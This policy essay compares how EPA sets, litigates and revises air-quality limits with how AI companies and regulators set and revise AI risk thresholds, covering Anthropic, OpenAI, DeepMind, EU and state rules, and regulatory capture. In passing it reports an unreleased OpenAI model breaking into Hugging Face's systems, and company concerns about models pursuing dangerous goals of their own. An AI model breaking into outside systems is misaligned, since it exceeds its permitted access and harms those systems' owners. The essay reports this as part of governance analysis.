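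In *American Lung Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), Judge Tatel sent the decision back to EPA. He wrote that all pollution is local in some sense, and that EPA had not explained why repeated attacks among thousands of people were not a public health problem. An agency with this much power over people's lives, he wrote, has "the heaviest of obligations to explain and expose every step of its reasoning". But he accepted that EPA might lawfully decide that 41,500 people were too few to justify a national limit, as long as it described the standard it was applying. EPA settled the matter only in 2010, when it adopted a one-hour limit of 0.075 ppm.

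EPA's next defeat concerned its annual limit for soot, which it kept at 15 µg/m³ in 2006 although CASAC had urged 12 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit faulted the agency for not explaining how 15 would protect people from short periods of dirty air, or from illnesses caused by long exposure. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA’s 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS* (2009), the judges left the limit in force while EPA reconsidered it so that people would keep some protection. Although the states and health groups had won, the limit stayed at 15 for almost four more years before EPA cut it to 12.

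EPA fared better in court over ozone. Mississippi and industry groups challenged Stephen Johnson's 2008 limit of 0.075 ppm as too strict, while other states and health groups challenged it as too weak. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' challenges to the health limit, reasoning that Johnson's choice was not irrational just because the evidence could also support a different conclusion. The judges sent back only the secondary limit, which President Bush had settled, because EPA had never determined how much protection crops and forests needed.

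*Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019), which concerned the 2015 ozone limit of 0.070 ppm, ended in much the same way. The challengers, including a coal company, argued that a limit must be attainable everywhere. The court answered that Congress had addressed this by letting EPA relax enforcement case by case "rather than watering down" the national limit. It upheld the health limit and sent the secondary limit back to EPA again. It cancelled only an exemption for companies that had already applied for permits.

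In these four cases EPA lost twice on health, both times after refusing to tighten a limit. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a 2026 request for Supreme Court review on behalf of 25 states, points out that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tightened health limit as substantively arbitrary, and concludes that this kind of review barely restrains the agency. The court did reject revised limits on coarse particles in 1999, because the measure EPA had chosen also counted fine ones. The Clean Air Act itself is probably part of the reason tightened limits tend to survive, since it requires a margin of safety, which makes scientific doubt a better argument for a strict limit than for a loose one. A law that required officials to balance safety against cost would give industry many more grounds for challenging a strict limit.

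### An agency asks to lose

In *Kentucky v. EPA*, industry groups and 25 states challenged the 2024 rule that cut the annual soot limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³. Another 16 states and health and environmental groups joined EPA in defending the rule, and EPA's lawyers argued for it in court on 16 December 2024.

President Trump took office the following month, and in February 2025 EPA asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the limit. It told them twice that it planned to write a replacement. In November it instead asked them to cancel the rule. It now agreed with industry that the Biden EPA had lacked the power to revise the limit early without a "thorough review" and should have considered costs. It called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". EPA did not dispute the health evidence for a limit of 9 in either argument.

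On 26 June 2026, three judges unanimously refused. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, a Reagan appointee, wrote that the Act allows early revisions without a full review, and that Supreme Court precedent rules out considering costs.

The states had also argued that EPA was really pursuing climate policy and environmental justice, because an executive order from President Biden on those subjects had prompted the review. Ginsburg found nothing in the record to support this. EPA had told commenters that it did not intend the rule to reduce greenhouse gases, and the Administrator had followed the advice of CASAC, which the states did not accuse of improper motives. Ginsburg was probably right about this rule, but judging an agency's motives from the record has a weakness, because the agency writes most of it. A judge reading EPA's published reasons in 1979 would have learned little about the economic worries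 behind Douglas Costle's ozone limit.

The judges also accepted EPA's reasons for departing from its 2020 decision, including new studies and a reassessment of the older ones. The states reply that the evidence had hardly changed and that the important change was political. They have a point about the reassessment, which EPA described as a matter of judgement. But the law allows a new Administrator to judge differently if the reasons are public and fit the evidence. Ginsburg added that the record could support limits other than 9, so the ruling would not prevent EPA from choosing another number through a proper rulemaking.

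### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Many people expected this to weaken regulation.

*Loper Bright* helped a regulation survive in *Kentucky*. The judges owed no deference to EPA's new view that it had lacked the power to act, so they read the Act themselves and found that EPA had that power. Even under the old rule, they might have discounted a view adopted in the middle of a lawsuit. *Loper Bright* made little difference to the choice of 9, because it also requires judges to respect a power that Congress has expressly given to an agency, and the Act leaves the level of each standard to the "judgment of the Administrator". Legislators who want courts to respect an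 expert AI threshold should say just as plainly which official has the power to choose it.

### Why the refusal matters

If the judges had cancelled the rule just because EPA and its opponents both asked them to, the limit would have returned to 12 without EPA having to publish a proposal, consult CASAC, answer public comments or explain why 12 was safe. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes such requests as a pattern in the Trump administration and part of a wider effort to avoid the full rulemaking process. EPA can still abandon the limit of 9, but it must go through that process and then defend the result in court.

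This protection has limits. The judges refused to cancel the rule because they found EPA's legal arguments wrong, and they could have cancelled it if they had agreed. The outcome also depended on the states and health groups that had joined the case while EPA was still defending the limit. After EPA changed sides, only they wanted to keep it, and the health groups asked the judges to stop waiting and rule.

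Courts also cannot make an agency support a limit. Under a separate court order, EPA told states in October 2026 how it would decide which areas violate the limit. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA added that it did not believe the limit should be implemented.

On 28 August, the states and the industry groups each asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which requires the agreement of four of the nine justices (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). Jones listed both petitions as unresolved on 17 November, and the limit remains in force in the meantime. In both petitions, the challengers ask whether EPA must complete a thorough review to revise a limit early, and whether it must consider costs before starting such a revision. They do not ask whether 9 is the right number, so the Court could overturn the limit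 without deciding whether it protects health.

The states also complain that the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule under a section of the Act that EPA had never relied on and that a judge first raised at the hearing. If true, that would be a serious objection, because courts are supposed to judge an agency by its own reasons. But Ginsburg's opinion quotes EPA's 2024 reply to commenters, which cited that section as authority to revise the standards. The justices may be more interested in the states' warning that the ruling gives EPA too much unguided power, though addressing it would mean revisiting what the Court decided in *Whitman*.

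### What litigation costs

| Case | Limit at issue | Outcome | Years from EPA's decision to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Lung Association* (1998) | No five-minute limit on sulphur dioxide | Sent back | 1.7 |
| *American Farm Bureau* (2009) | Soot, 15 µg/m³ a year | Sent back, but left in force | 2.4 |
| *Mississippi* (2013) | Ozone, 0.075 ppm | Health limit upheld; secondary limit sent back | 5.3 |
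| *Murray Energy* (2019) | Ozone, 0.070 ppm | Health limit upheld; secondary limit sent back | 3.9 |
| *Kentucky* (2026) | Soot, 9 µg/m³ a year | Upheld | 2.3 |

These rulings took about three years on average, and when EPA lost, it needed more time to respond. Some challenges have gone without a ruling. The lawsuit against the 2020 decision to keep the soot limit at 12 has been on hold for more than five years, after nine requests from the government.

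Lawsuits also favour organisations that can pay for them. The industry side in *Kentucky* included national associations for oil, chemicals, mining and paper, and the other side included the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club. Someone with asthma who lives near a refinery could hardly have brought the 1998 case alone. The Act reduces this advantage a little by letting judges award legal costs.

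Both court defeats over health limits eventually led to stricter limits, though the rulings required only better reasons. A new administration made the change each time, so the rulings may have mattered less than the elections. The benefit of court review is easier to see in *Kentucky*, where a court prevented an unexplained repeal. That protection seems worth a few years of litigation for a safety limit, as long as the limit stays in force while the judges decide.

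### Who can sue over an AI threshold?

| Threshold | Who can go to court | What the court could decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A developer that the AI Office fines or restricts; EU governments; rarely anyone else | Whether the decision was lawful; the size of a fine |
| California and New York laws | The state's attorney general | Whether the developer met its duties, such as following its own framework |
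| White House accord | Probably nobody | – |
| Company frameworks | Investors, over misleading statements; victims, after harm | Mostly whether the company owes them money |

A developer can challenge a fine or an order in the EU's courts. A citizen or campaign group would have to show that the decision affects it directly and individually, which very few manage. If the AI Office quietly tolerates a weak threshold, there may be no decision to challenge. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office, but a complaint does not start a court review of the threshold.

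California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but not because they think a threshold is too lax. New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Since these laws let developers write their own thresholds, a judge would mostly compare a company's conduct with what the company itself wrote. Developers can also ask a court to strike down the state law.

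Nobody has an obvious right to enforce the voluntary White House accord. If officials turned the minimum standards due in January 2027 into a binding federal rule, people affected could challenge it much as they would other rules.

Investors may have the clearest legal interest in what a company writes about its threshold. If Anthropic's statements to them about automated AI research were misleading, those who lost money could sue. People who fear an attack could not sue on those grounds to demand a stricter threshold. Victims of an attack might sue the developer for negligence and cite its framework as evidence, but by then the threshold would have failed to prevent the attack.

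So for now, the people who bear the risk have almost no way to make a developer answer Tatel's question of why this amount of harm is acceptable.

### What a reviewable threshold would need

Courts have no general power to review a private company's threshold for acceptable risk. A public body would first have to set the threshold or formally approve the developer's version. The law would also need to give courts a test for judging the threshold. The test could be fairly broad, since "requisite to protect the public health" has been enough for EPA, but it should specify which harms count and whether officials may consider costs.

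The official would also have to keep a public record of the evidence, advice and objections, and explain why the threshold is not one step stricter or looser. In 1998, Tatel used the numbers in EPA's record to calculate the 41,500 and ask why they did not matter. If a company publishes only a capability threshold, a judge has no similar numbers to work with.

Arranging for someone to sue is harder, because US federal courts require a concrete injury, even if Congress would like to let everyone sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule added a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, which implied that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would fall ill.

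AI catastrophes would not fit this reasoning well. Take the opening example, in which a release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, and suppose that an attack would kill 1,000 of 340 million Americans:

added risk per person per year = 1/10,000 × 1,000/340,000,000

= about 3 in 10 billion

Over 70 years, that is a risk of roughly 1 in 50 million per person. A group with 500,000 members would lose an average of 0.01 members, even though the danger to the country is serious.

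A rival developer might find it easier to sue, because it could show an ordinary commercial injury if it had paid for strong safeguards and was losing customers to a company with a laxer threshold. But it would sue only when that suited its business. States are better placed to represent the public, and 41 of them took sides in *Kentucky*, though they too must show an injury in federal court. State courts can set looser rules on who may sue, so a state AI law could let residents or public-interest groups bring cases there.

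### Dangerous evidence and fast releases

A judge seldom needs the details that would make a public record useful to attackers, such as exactly how a model solved a problem in making a pathogen. Hong and colleagues published how many novices completed each laboratory task without publishing instructions for making a virus. An AI regulator could likewise publish its threshold, risk estimates and reasons, and give the hazardous details to the court under seal. Independent experts with security clearance could then challenge the sealed evidence on the public's behalf. A judge should decide what stays secret, because developers would be tempted to call commercially awkward facts dangerous.

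Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic revises its policy so often that a court would usually be ruling on a threshold that had already been replaced several times. Legislators can shorten the wait by sending challenges straight to an appeals court. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app sent them to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled within seven months of the company's lawsuit. The government had offered classified evidence, but the judges upheld the law on the public record alone.

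Seven months is still too long for a dispute over one model. Courts would do better to review the general rule, including the threshold, the required tests and the burden of proof, and let a regulator apply it to each release. Some disputes over single releases would still be urgent. A developer whose model is wrongly blocked loses sales until a judge corrects the mistake. But if the regulator wrongly clears a model and the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), a later ruling cannot recover the copies. The law could therefore require a public notice period before any release of weights, short but long enough for a judge to decide whether to pause it.

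## How often should thresholds change, and who can force it?

Courts can also order an official to reconsider an old limit if the law sets a deadline for doing so. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed EPA to revise its air quality standards but didn't require it to. In 1977 Congress required the Administrator to complete a "thorough review" of every standard, and of the science behind it, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to make whatever revisions were appropriate. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the standards on the same cycle, about a year earlier.

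The D.C. Circuit called this duty an "action-forcing device" that stops the limits from falling too far behind the evidence. Without such a duty, an agency has good reasons to leave a limit alone. Any revision angers someone and usually leads to a lawsuit, while leaving an old limit in place gives opponents no new decision to challenge. Even the first lead limit came about only because the Natural Resources Defense Council and others sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*.

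### Thirty years for lead

The Research Service says the five-year schedule is "rarely met". The table covers three pollutants and includes decisions to keep a limit unchanged. The sulphur dioxide dates come from EPA's *Timeline of Sulfur Dioxide National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*.

| Pollutant | Decisions on the health limit | Years between decisions | Years since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
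| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 | 10 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1971, 1996, 2010, 2019 | 25, 14, 9 | 7 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994, 2011 | 17 | 15 |

EPA came much closer to the five-year deadline with its ozone standards, which it decided on in October 2015 and again in December 2020. But Administrator Andrew Wheeler finished the second review that quickly partly by postponing work on many of CASAC's comments on the science.

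For lead, EPA updated its summary of the research in 1986 and 1990, and its staff wrote a policy paper in 1990. EPA then stopped work without making a decision. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued in May 2004, and EPA admitted that it had missed its deadlines. The two sides disagreed only about how much more time EPA should get. The coalition proposed a deadline of May 2006 for the final rule, and EPA wanted until June 2009.

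In *Missouri Coalition for the Environment v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), Judge Richard Webber found that EPA had "blatantly disregarded" Congress's instructions. He also rejected the coalition's timetable, because a rushed review could not deal properly with the health questions. He ordered a decision by September 2008 and set dates for each draft. EPA announced a new limit that October, set at a tenth of the old one.

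The delay did less damage than it might seem from the numbers. Lead emissions fell by more than 99% between 1970 and 2007, mainly because new cars had catalytic converters that leaded petrol would have ruined. By 2008 only two small areas still violated the old limit. But about one in six of the 111 counties with monitors violated the new one, so some people had been breathing air that EPA would have judged unsafe if it had reviewed the limit earlier.

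The carbon monoxide case went much the same way, except that EPA ultimately left the limit unchanged. EPA conceded that it had last reviewed the limit in 1994 and asked for until October 2012. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), Judge Jeffrey White noted that the agency had planned or completed similar work on other pollutants faster, and he gave it until May 2011.

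A judge can therefore make EPA decide but cannot dictate the decision, which affects who sues. *NAAQS* (2026), an April survey by the law firm Jenner & Block, found that EPA was late with its reviews of ozone, lead, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Lawsuits to speed them up were "noticeably absent" because environmental groups expected to dislike the results. EPA must still make a decision on nitrogen oxides in 2028, ten years after its last one, under a settlement of an earlier suit reported in Inside EPA's *EPA moves to enter NOx NAAQS deadline deal* (2024).

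Congress intended the five-year duty to apply no matter who held office. In practice, enforcing it depends on outsiders who are willing to sue, and they have little reason to sue when they distrust the current Administrator.

### Making EPA apply the soot limit

Outsiders have more to gain from suing when EPA has already set a limit they like. After adopting the soot limit of 9 µg/m³ in February 2024, the agency had two years to name the areas that violated it. Until it does, those areas don't have to start planning how to comply. EPA missed the deadline, and in April 2026 a coalition of health, community and environmental groups sued. Ten states took the same side.

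On 17 July a federal judge in California ordered EPA to name the areas by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The order came only three months after the groups sued, because the Act set a clear date and EPA had missed it. Even so, EPA will name the areas a year late, and it says it doesn't believe in the limit.

### Early revision works in both directions

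Congress also let the EPA Administrator revise standards "earlier or more frequently" than every five years. The challengers in *Kentucky v. EPA* wanted early revisions to follow a thorough review too. EPA admitted it had not done such a review before lowering the soot limit in 2024.

The D.C. Circuit ruled in June 2026 that EPA didn't have to complete a thorough review before revising an air quality standard early. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough" review every five years, but the next sentence, which allows earlier action, doesn't use that word. The judges also pointed out that the 1970 Act already let EPA revise its standards, and that the 1977 amendment didn't take that power away. They thought requiring a full review every time would defeat the purpose of early revision. By 2021 EPA knew of new studies that might justify a stricter soot limit. It wrote a supplement to its 2019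 science assessment instead of starting again, and finished it in May 2022.

The next Administrator can use the same shortcut. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told Law360 that the current EPA wanted to reconsider the soot limit and now knows it can do "sort of a shorthand version" of the review. The EPA would still have to go through a public rulemaking and do a thorough review every five years. But the 2020 and 2024 Administrators reached opposite conclusions from overlapping evidence, so a third Administrator could probably find reasons to change the limit again.

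A limit that changed with every presidency could be replaced before the states' clean-up plans took effect. That risk seems worth taking, because otherwise officials would keep a limit they already know is too weak while they reread studies that would not change their minds. Both pending petitions raise this question, so the Supreme Court may still decide otherwise.

### How AI companies have revised their thresholds

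AI companies have the opposite problem. They revise their thresholds often and need no outsider's permission. The table lists the main changes.

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Better tracking of its own compliance | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | – |
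| Anthropic, May 2025 | – | Protection against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | The commitment to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Its trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Published reports on safeguards; attention to misaligned models used inside the company | Mass manipulation as a tracked risk; the ban on releasing models above "medium" risk |
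| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation | – |

Some of these changes look like ordinary corrections. Anthropic's online history of its policy (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company disclosed this itself and then doubled the interval to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" testing. EPA used a similar argument when it asked judges for more time, but Anthropic could make the change without persuading a judge.

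The May 2025 change is harder to assess. Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. On 14 May the company widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. Companies tend to discover which parts of a standard are unrealistic when they first have to meet it, and stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is very difficult. But a company that wanted an easier standard would have made the same change at the same time.

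Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 was much larger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in the new version, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

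Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that its models were not pursuing dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic withdrew this commitment when it was about to become burdensome.

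Smaller edits can matter too. In February, Anthropic's AI research threshold compared progress with 2018 to 2024. By July, one of its baselines was the fastest rate the company had sustained without much help from AI. A company's fastest stretch is usually faster than its seven-year average, so this change probably made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, which counts against the suspicion that it had raised the threshold to avoid meeting it.

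OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, immediately before releasing its model o3 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk and had dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium risk". The new requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, is not obviously weaker, because the old rule also applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as stronger. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work.

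Five months after OpenAI removed its threshold for this danger, Google DeepMind added one. One company may have been wrong, or they may have had different models in mind. Neither had to respond to the other's reasons, whereas an EPA Administrator must respond to those of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC).

### Rewriting a threshold after reaching it

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

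OpenAI's threshold led the company to pause some of Astra's training for two weeks, keep its largest planned training run on hold and stop many related projects until they met a tougher security standard. This is better evidence that a company will accept a costly delay than anything in Anthropic's record. OpenAI also announced stricter safety measures than before.

But a company has the strongest reason to move a threshold when one of its valuable models is near it. OpenAI could have rewritten its definition of Critical so that Astra fell safely below it, and no outsider could have stopped the change. It would have been safer to judge Astra under the old definition and apply the new one only to later models.

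### Review duties in AI law

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. Signatories must explain each revision in a changelog and send the revised framework to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Act requires the European Commission to change the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with technology. The European Parliament or the member states can block such a change.

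California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the amount of computation that makes a model a "frontier" model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them. New York's law also requires developers to review their frameworks every year. In Illinois, outside auditors will regularly check whether a company follows its framework, starting in 2028, but they won't be able to make it adopt a stricter one.

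These duties may not cover companies' voluntary policies, because companies can keep those policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework in California and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents. A company could therefore weaken a voluntary promise without changing the text that California requires it to justify.

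Deadlines are also much easier to enforce than general duties. EPA lost the lead and carbon monoxide cases quickly because nobody could dispute that five years had passed. If the Commission left the compute threshold at 10^25 for a decade, a critic would have to prove that a change had become "necessary", and the Commission could argue about that for years.

### Why five years is too long

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Two years and eight months later, it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level for hacking. With reviews every five years, the first would have come in December 2028. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met less than nine months after rewriting it.

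The arithmetic points the same way. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold.

growth over five years = 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = about 59,000-fold

If the pace doubles, the five-year figure is about 3.5 billion. These figures are illustrations, and nobody should expect danger to grow in proportion to effective compute. But they show how different a model at the end of such a cycle would be from the models officials studied at the beginning. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase, which takes only seven and a half months at the normal pace and less than four at double the pace.

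Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that officials who respond too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Frequent revision makes this choice easier because officials can correct mistakes sooner.

A capability threshold has to change whenever the evidence behind it does, but a new model is no reason to change the accepted risk, such as the 1 in 10,000 in the opening example. If officials raised the accepted risk every few months, the public could fairly suspect them of adjusting it to fit the latest release. Reviewing it every four or five years would be enough, while the capability thresholds and tests need to be reviewed at least every year.

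### Fixed dates or triggers?

A fixed date makes officials review a threshold even when nothing has gone wrong, and it gives outsiders a deadline to enforce. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to events. Under a yearly cycle, a model that reached a dangerous level in February might not be reviewed until December.

Reviews triggered by events can respond faster than scheduled ones. A law could require a review within weeks of a serious incident, a test result near the threshold or an unexpectedly large jump in ability. Incidents are the easiest to establish but come after some harm has occurred. Test results can give earlier warning, but the developer usually sees them first and may interpret them generously. A jump in ability is harder still to define, as the dispute over whether Anthropic's pace had doubled showed.

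The EU Code sensibly combines reviews triggered by specific events with a yearly review, in case nobody acts on a trigger. Under the Code, the developer judges whether a trigger has occurred. A regulator or its scientific panel should also be able to start a review.

The law should also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline, so that enforcement doesn't depend on someone being willing to sue. In 1984, Congress provided that burying untreated hazardous waste would become illegal if EPA failed to write treatment rules on time, which gave industry a reason to want the rules finished. For AI, if the regulator missed a review, the advisers' recommended threshold could take effect until the regulator made its own decision. This would work only if the regulator could not easily replace the advisers.

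### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

A one-way rule makes a limit easier to tighten than to loosen. *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, compares the whole Clean Air Act to a ratchet that makes its mandates "ever more stringent". The Act's air quality standards don't fit that description well, since EPA loosened the ozone limit in 1979 and has kept the carbon monoxide limit unchanged through three reviews.

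The Act does contain a narrower one-way rule. If EPA relaxes a health limit, areas that had not yet met the old limit must keep controls at least as strict as before.

The US rules on appliances go much further, barring the Energy Department from amending a standard to let a product use more energy. In 2004 a federal appeals court relied on this ban to stop the Bush administration from weakening an air conditioner standard that the Clinton administration had issued in its last days in office.

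That case also illustrates the main objection to one-way rules: they lock in early mistakes, and early AI thresholds will certainly contain some. Experts predicted that AI would more than double novices' success in the virus laboratory trial, but it did not. A permanent threshold based on their forecast might have blocked useful models for no benefit. Officials who know they can never loosen a threshold may also set a weak one to begin with.

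Officials should therefore be allowed to loosen thresholds, but through a slower process than the one for tightening them. They can correct a threshold that is too strict, but nobody can take back a dangerous model's weights once they are published. Loosening should require published evidence, written advice from independent experts and a period for public comment. The looser threshold should never apply to a model that developers have already begun testing against the old one.

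Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, and this is hard to judge from a revision's wording. Anthropic's February rewrite, for example, added reports but also removed a promise. A practical test is whether the new policy would allow the release of any model that the old one would have blocked. If it would, the slower process should apply, whatever else the revision adds.

A tighter threshold could then take effect at once, provided the regulator fully reviews it within a year and confirms, changes or withdraws it. The deadline would limit how long an overreaction could last. The review would also be less likely to run late, as many air quality reviews have, because developers would have the money and motive to sue if the regulator missed the deadline.

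## How do regulated companies influence the thresholds?

Companies can influence a threshold long before there is a rule to challenge in court. They can help draft the rule, supply the evidence for it, pay the auditors who check compliance, hire officials and experts, and spend money on elections. Much of this is legal, and some of it helps, because regulators who didn't listen to developers would know too little about their models to set a sensible threshold.

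### What would prove capture?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad rules that officials devised on their own and good rules that industry successfully lobbied for. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Almost every rule would count as captured under that definition, so the narrower one is more useful.

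It is also hard to apply. Wei's group held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the goals will disagree about which outcomes harm the public. Most did not think companies had captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. The older worry that large companies would use regulation to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews.

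Experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. One thought that company policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation. The later state laws on company frameworks fit that view, though legislators might have chosen the same design because nobody knew enough to write a better one.

Newer research has catalogued companies' influence without measuring its effect. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a researchers' discussion group, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Two people labelled each article independently and at first agreed completely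 on only 21 of the 100. Several of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology, can occur without changing any rule.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The group may have been right, or the officials may have agreed with it already. A convincing case would need three kinds of evidence:

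- documents or testimony showing that officials changed the threshold because a company asked them to
- a reason to think the change left the public worse off
- no better explanation, such as new data

A stated risk threshold makes it much easier to notice when companies have persuaded officials to loosen a limit. If officials raise the accepted yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after a series of private meetings, anyone can see that the accepted risk is ten times higher and ask what the public got in return. When officials reword a capability threshold, it is much harder to tell whether they have accepted more risk.

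### Drafting the EU Code

The best-documented AI case is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and lobby papers. Euronews (2025) reported their finding that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had more access to the drafting than others did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

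Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access. Two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

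This is good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that it affected the Code. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. These changes went in the direction the companies wanted and followed private lobbying. But the US government also pressed the Commission, in a letter from its mission to the EU, and the drafts don't show who obtained which change. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the finished Code, which suggests that it didn't get everything it wanted.

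Companies influence the thresholds most by defining the risk they will accept. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this allows value judgements to pass as technical ones. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming that Astra could have done the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but a developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much safer-looking score for an identical model. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such choices arise and make every developer explain its own. Officials could then compare companies even if they never set a risk level themselves.

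Compute thresholds are an easier target for lobbyists because changing one number can exempt a company. A European researcher told Wei's group that companies had tried to raise the threshold in the AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

Companies also have more people to make their case. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, five US technology companies spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. Officials can't easily equalise lobbying budgets, but they can publish what each company asked for and explain each change between drafts.

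### Attacking the evidence: the Six Cities study

In air quality regulation, a long campaign over evidence centred on Harvard's Six Cities study. Douglas Dockery and his colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. This result and a much larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers supported EPA's first limits on fine particles in 1997.

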